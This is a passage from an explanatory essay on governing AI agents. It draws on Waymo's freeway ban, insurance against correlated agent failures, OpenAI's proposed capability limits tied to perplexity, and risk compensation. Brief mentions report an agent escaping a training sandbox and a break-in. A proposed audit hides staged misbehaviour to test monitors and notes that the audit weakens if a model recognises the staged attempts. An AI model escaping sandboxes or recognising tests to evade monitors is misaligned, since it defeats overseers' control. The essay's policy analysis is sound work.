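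California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, despite their good average safety record. Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. It then paused driverless freeway rides in every market but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that the company had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas.

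The ban is compatible with Waymo's figures. Most of the 270 million miles were probably on city streets, where the average is a better measure of safety. A car that enters a closed lane endangers the road crew whether or not it hits anyone, and fixes made after similar incidents in May hadn't worked. California applied something like a worst-case limit to freeway driving and left the rest of the service alone. Waymo can return to freeways once it shows that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. A company could similarly withdraw one of an agent's permissions after a near miss, instead of waiting for a loss or shutting down the whole system.

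Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, gave Sataua another reason to be cautious about the mileage. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the miles. Staff also help cars remotely when they have problems, so the record reflects that help as well as the cars' own driving. Reimer thinks matching human drivers is a reasonable starting point, but that driverless cars would have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand.

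Driving is far easier to measure than office work. Crashes can be counted per mile, and each one leaves a damaged car and often an insurance claim, so people outside the company know about it. Decades of records show how often human drivers crash. Nobody may ever notice a slightly wrong contract summary, and few companies know how often their clerks write one. Reid and colleagues observe that errors surface quickly in software, where programs can check the output. Legal work needs a qualified person to assess it, and a long-range plan has no right answer to compare it with. Office agents also face much more determined attacks than self-driving taxis do, because fraudsters work hard to deceive accounts departments.

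Even for invoices, a fair comparison takes a large sample. If clerks average 2 harmful payments per 10,000 actions and the agent averages 0.85, a company would need about 100,000 actions from each to tell the two rates apart reliably. In samples that size, it would expect 20 harmful payments from the clerks and 8 or 9 from the agent.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers have become more cautious about AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional general liability clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. These clauses apply mainly to claims by others. A company that loses its own money to a fraudulent bill would normally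 claim under a crime or cyber policy, so it needs to check the wording of that policy too.

An insurer may refuse cover even when the average risk is small, because it relies on its customers' losses being independent. Suppose it insures 1,000 invoice agents, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million. If they all come from one flaw in a shared model, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The expected payment is the same, but in the second case the insurer needs fifty times as much in reserve. It may therefore refuse cover because it fears that many agents will fail together, even if no single agent is especially dangerous.

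Some firms are trying to make agents insurable by setting standards for them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, published a standard for agents called AIUC-1 in 2025 and combines it with audits and insurance. An organisation that sells certificates and insurance benefits from certifying many agents, but it also has a reason to be strict, because lax certificates would lead to claims. That reason weakens if the policy pays out little compared with the harm an agent could do, because an insurer that pays at most $1 million loses no more from a $1 billion accident than from a $1 million one.

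### Limits that depend on safeguards

For the most capable models, neither test records nor insurance can establish that a catastrophe is unlikely enough. One response is a conditional limit, under which a developer may build a more capable model only after showing that its safeguards are good enough. This is a middle position between relying on safeguards alone and pausing. It reverses the usual burden of proof, under which development continues until somebody demonstrates a danger.

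On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for continuing to build smarter AI within such limits. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and the first would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. OpenAI added that in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, it had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". It wants shared rules so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind.

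The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes (2026) concluded in a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That seems right about the proposal as written, since a developer can't violate a limit that has no number. But a regulator could supply the number, the inspector and the penalty without changing the proposal's principle.

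OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the actual next words an average probability of one quarter (using the geometric mean) has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly make use of an intelligence that comes from training models to predict text. He proposes perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards and publishes OpenAI's own measurements, although they help competitors see where the company stands.

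Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's curve and offering to work on shared measures. He called loss, the logarithm of perplexity, an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be, which makes it potentially useful as an early warning. But he thinks it is a poor basis for a limit because it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Loss describes a model after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code and solve problems. A cap would therefore push laboratories to do more reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI suspended for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

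Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of the size of this gap by comparing open-weight reasoning models with the same underlying perplexity. Their scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence range 35% to 75%). If the same held for closed models, a year of progress would take about 23 months under a strict cap. Ivanov isn't sure it would, and treats halving the speed of progress as the most a cap could achieve, because laboratories would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't restrict.

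Perplexity could still help decide when a laboratory has to stop and test, but a limit also needs a test of the safeguards. One such test would hide 300 staged attempts at misbehaviour in a model's ordinary work. If the monitor catches all of them, it probably misses fewer than 1 in 100 attempts of that kind. An outside auditor could choose the attempts and repeat the test for each new model. The result would be less reliable if the model could recognise the staged attempts, and it would not rule out a catastrophe. But a developer could fail this test, unlike a promise to have adequate safeguards.

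### When safer agents get more power

People may respond to safety measures by taking more risks, but this doesn't always cancel the benefit. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had saved no lives overall, because better protected drivers drove less carefully and killed more pedestrians. Later research by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belts did save lives on balance.

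With AI agents the response is often deliberate. Dayos keeps its agent away from live software releases and security changes for now, but plans to reconsider some of these as safeguards improve. Suppose the invoice company is so pleased with its guardrail that it drops the $500 cap and gives the agent six times as much work. At the same error rate, the average daily loss is

6 × 0.85 × $2,000 = $10,200,

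slightly more than the agent originally lost with no safeguards at all.

That may be reasonable, because the agent now does six times as much and the company bears most of the losses. It is harder to defend when the company gets the benefits and the added risk falls on strangers, like Peltzman's pedestrians. A company can control the total by capping the combined losses from all its agents and treating each new permission or large increase in volume as a new deployment that has to fit under the cap. With a cap of $1,700 a day, it could give the agent six times the work only after cutting the loss per action to a sixth.

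Conditional limits have the same problem. If every improvement in monitoring permits a more capable model, better safeguards will make AI more powerful without necessarily making it safer. Whether the risk falls over time then depends on how much stricter each limit is than the last, which OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify.
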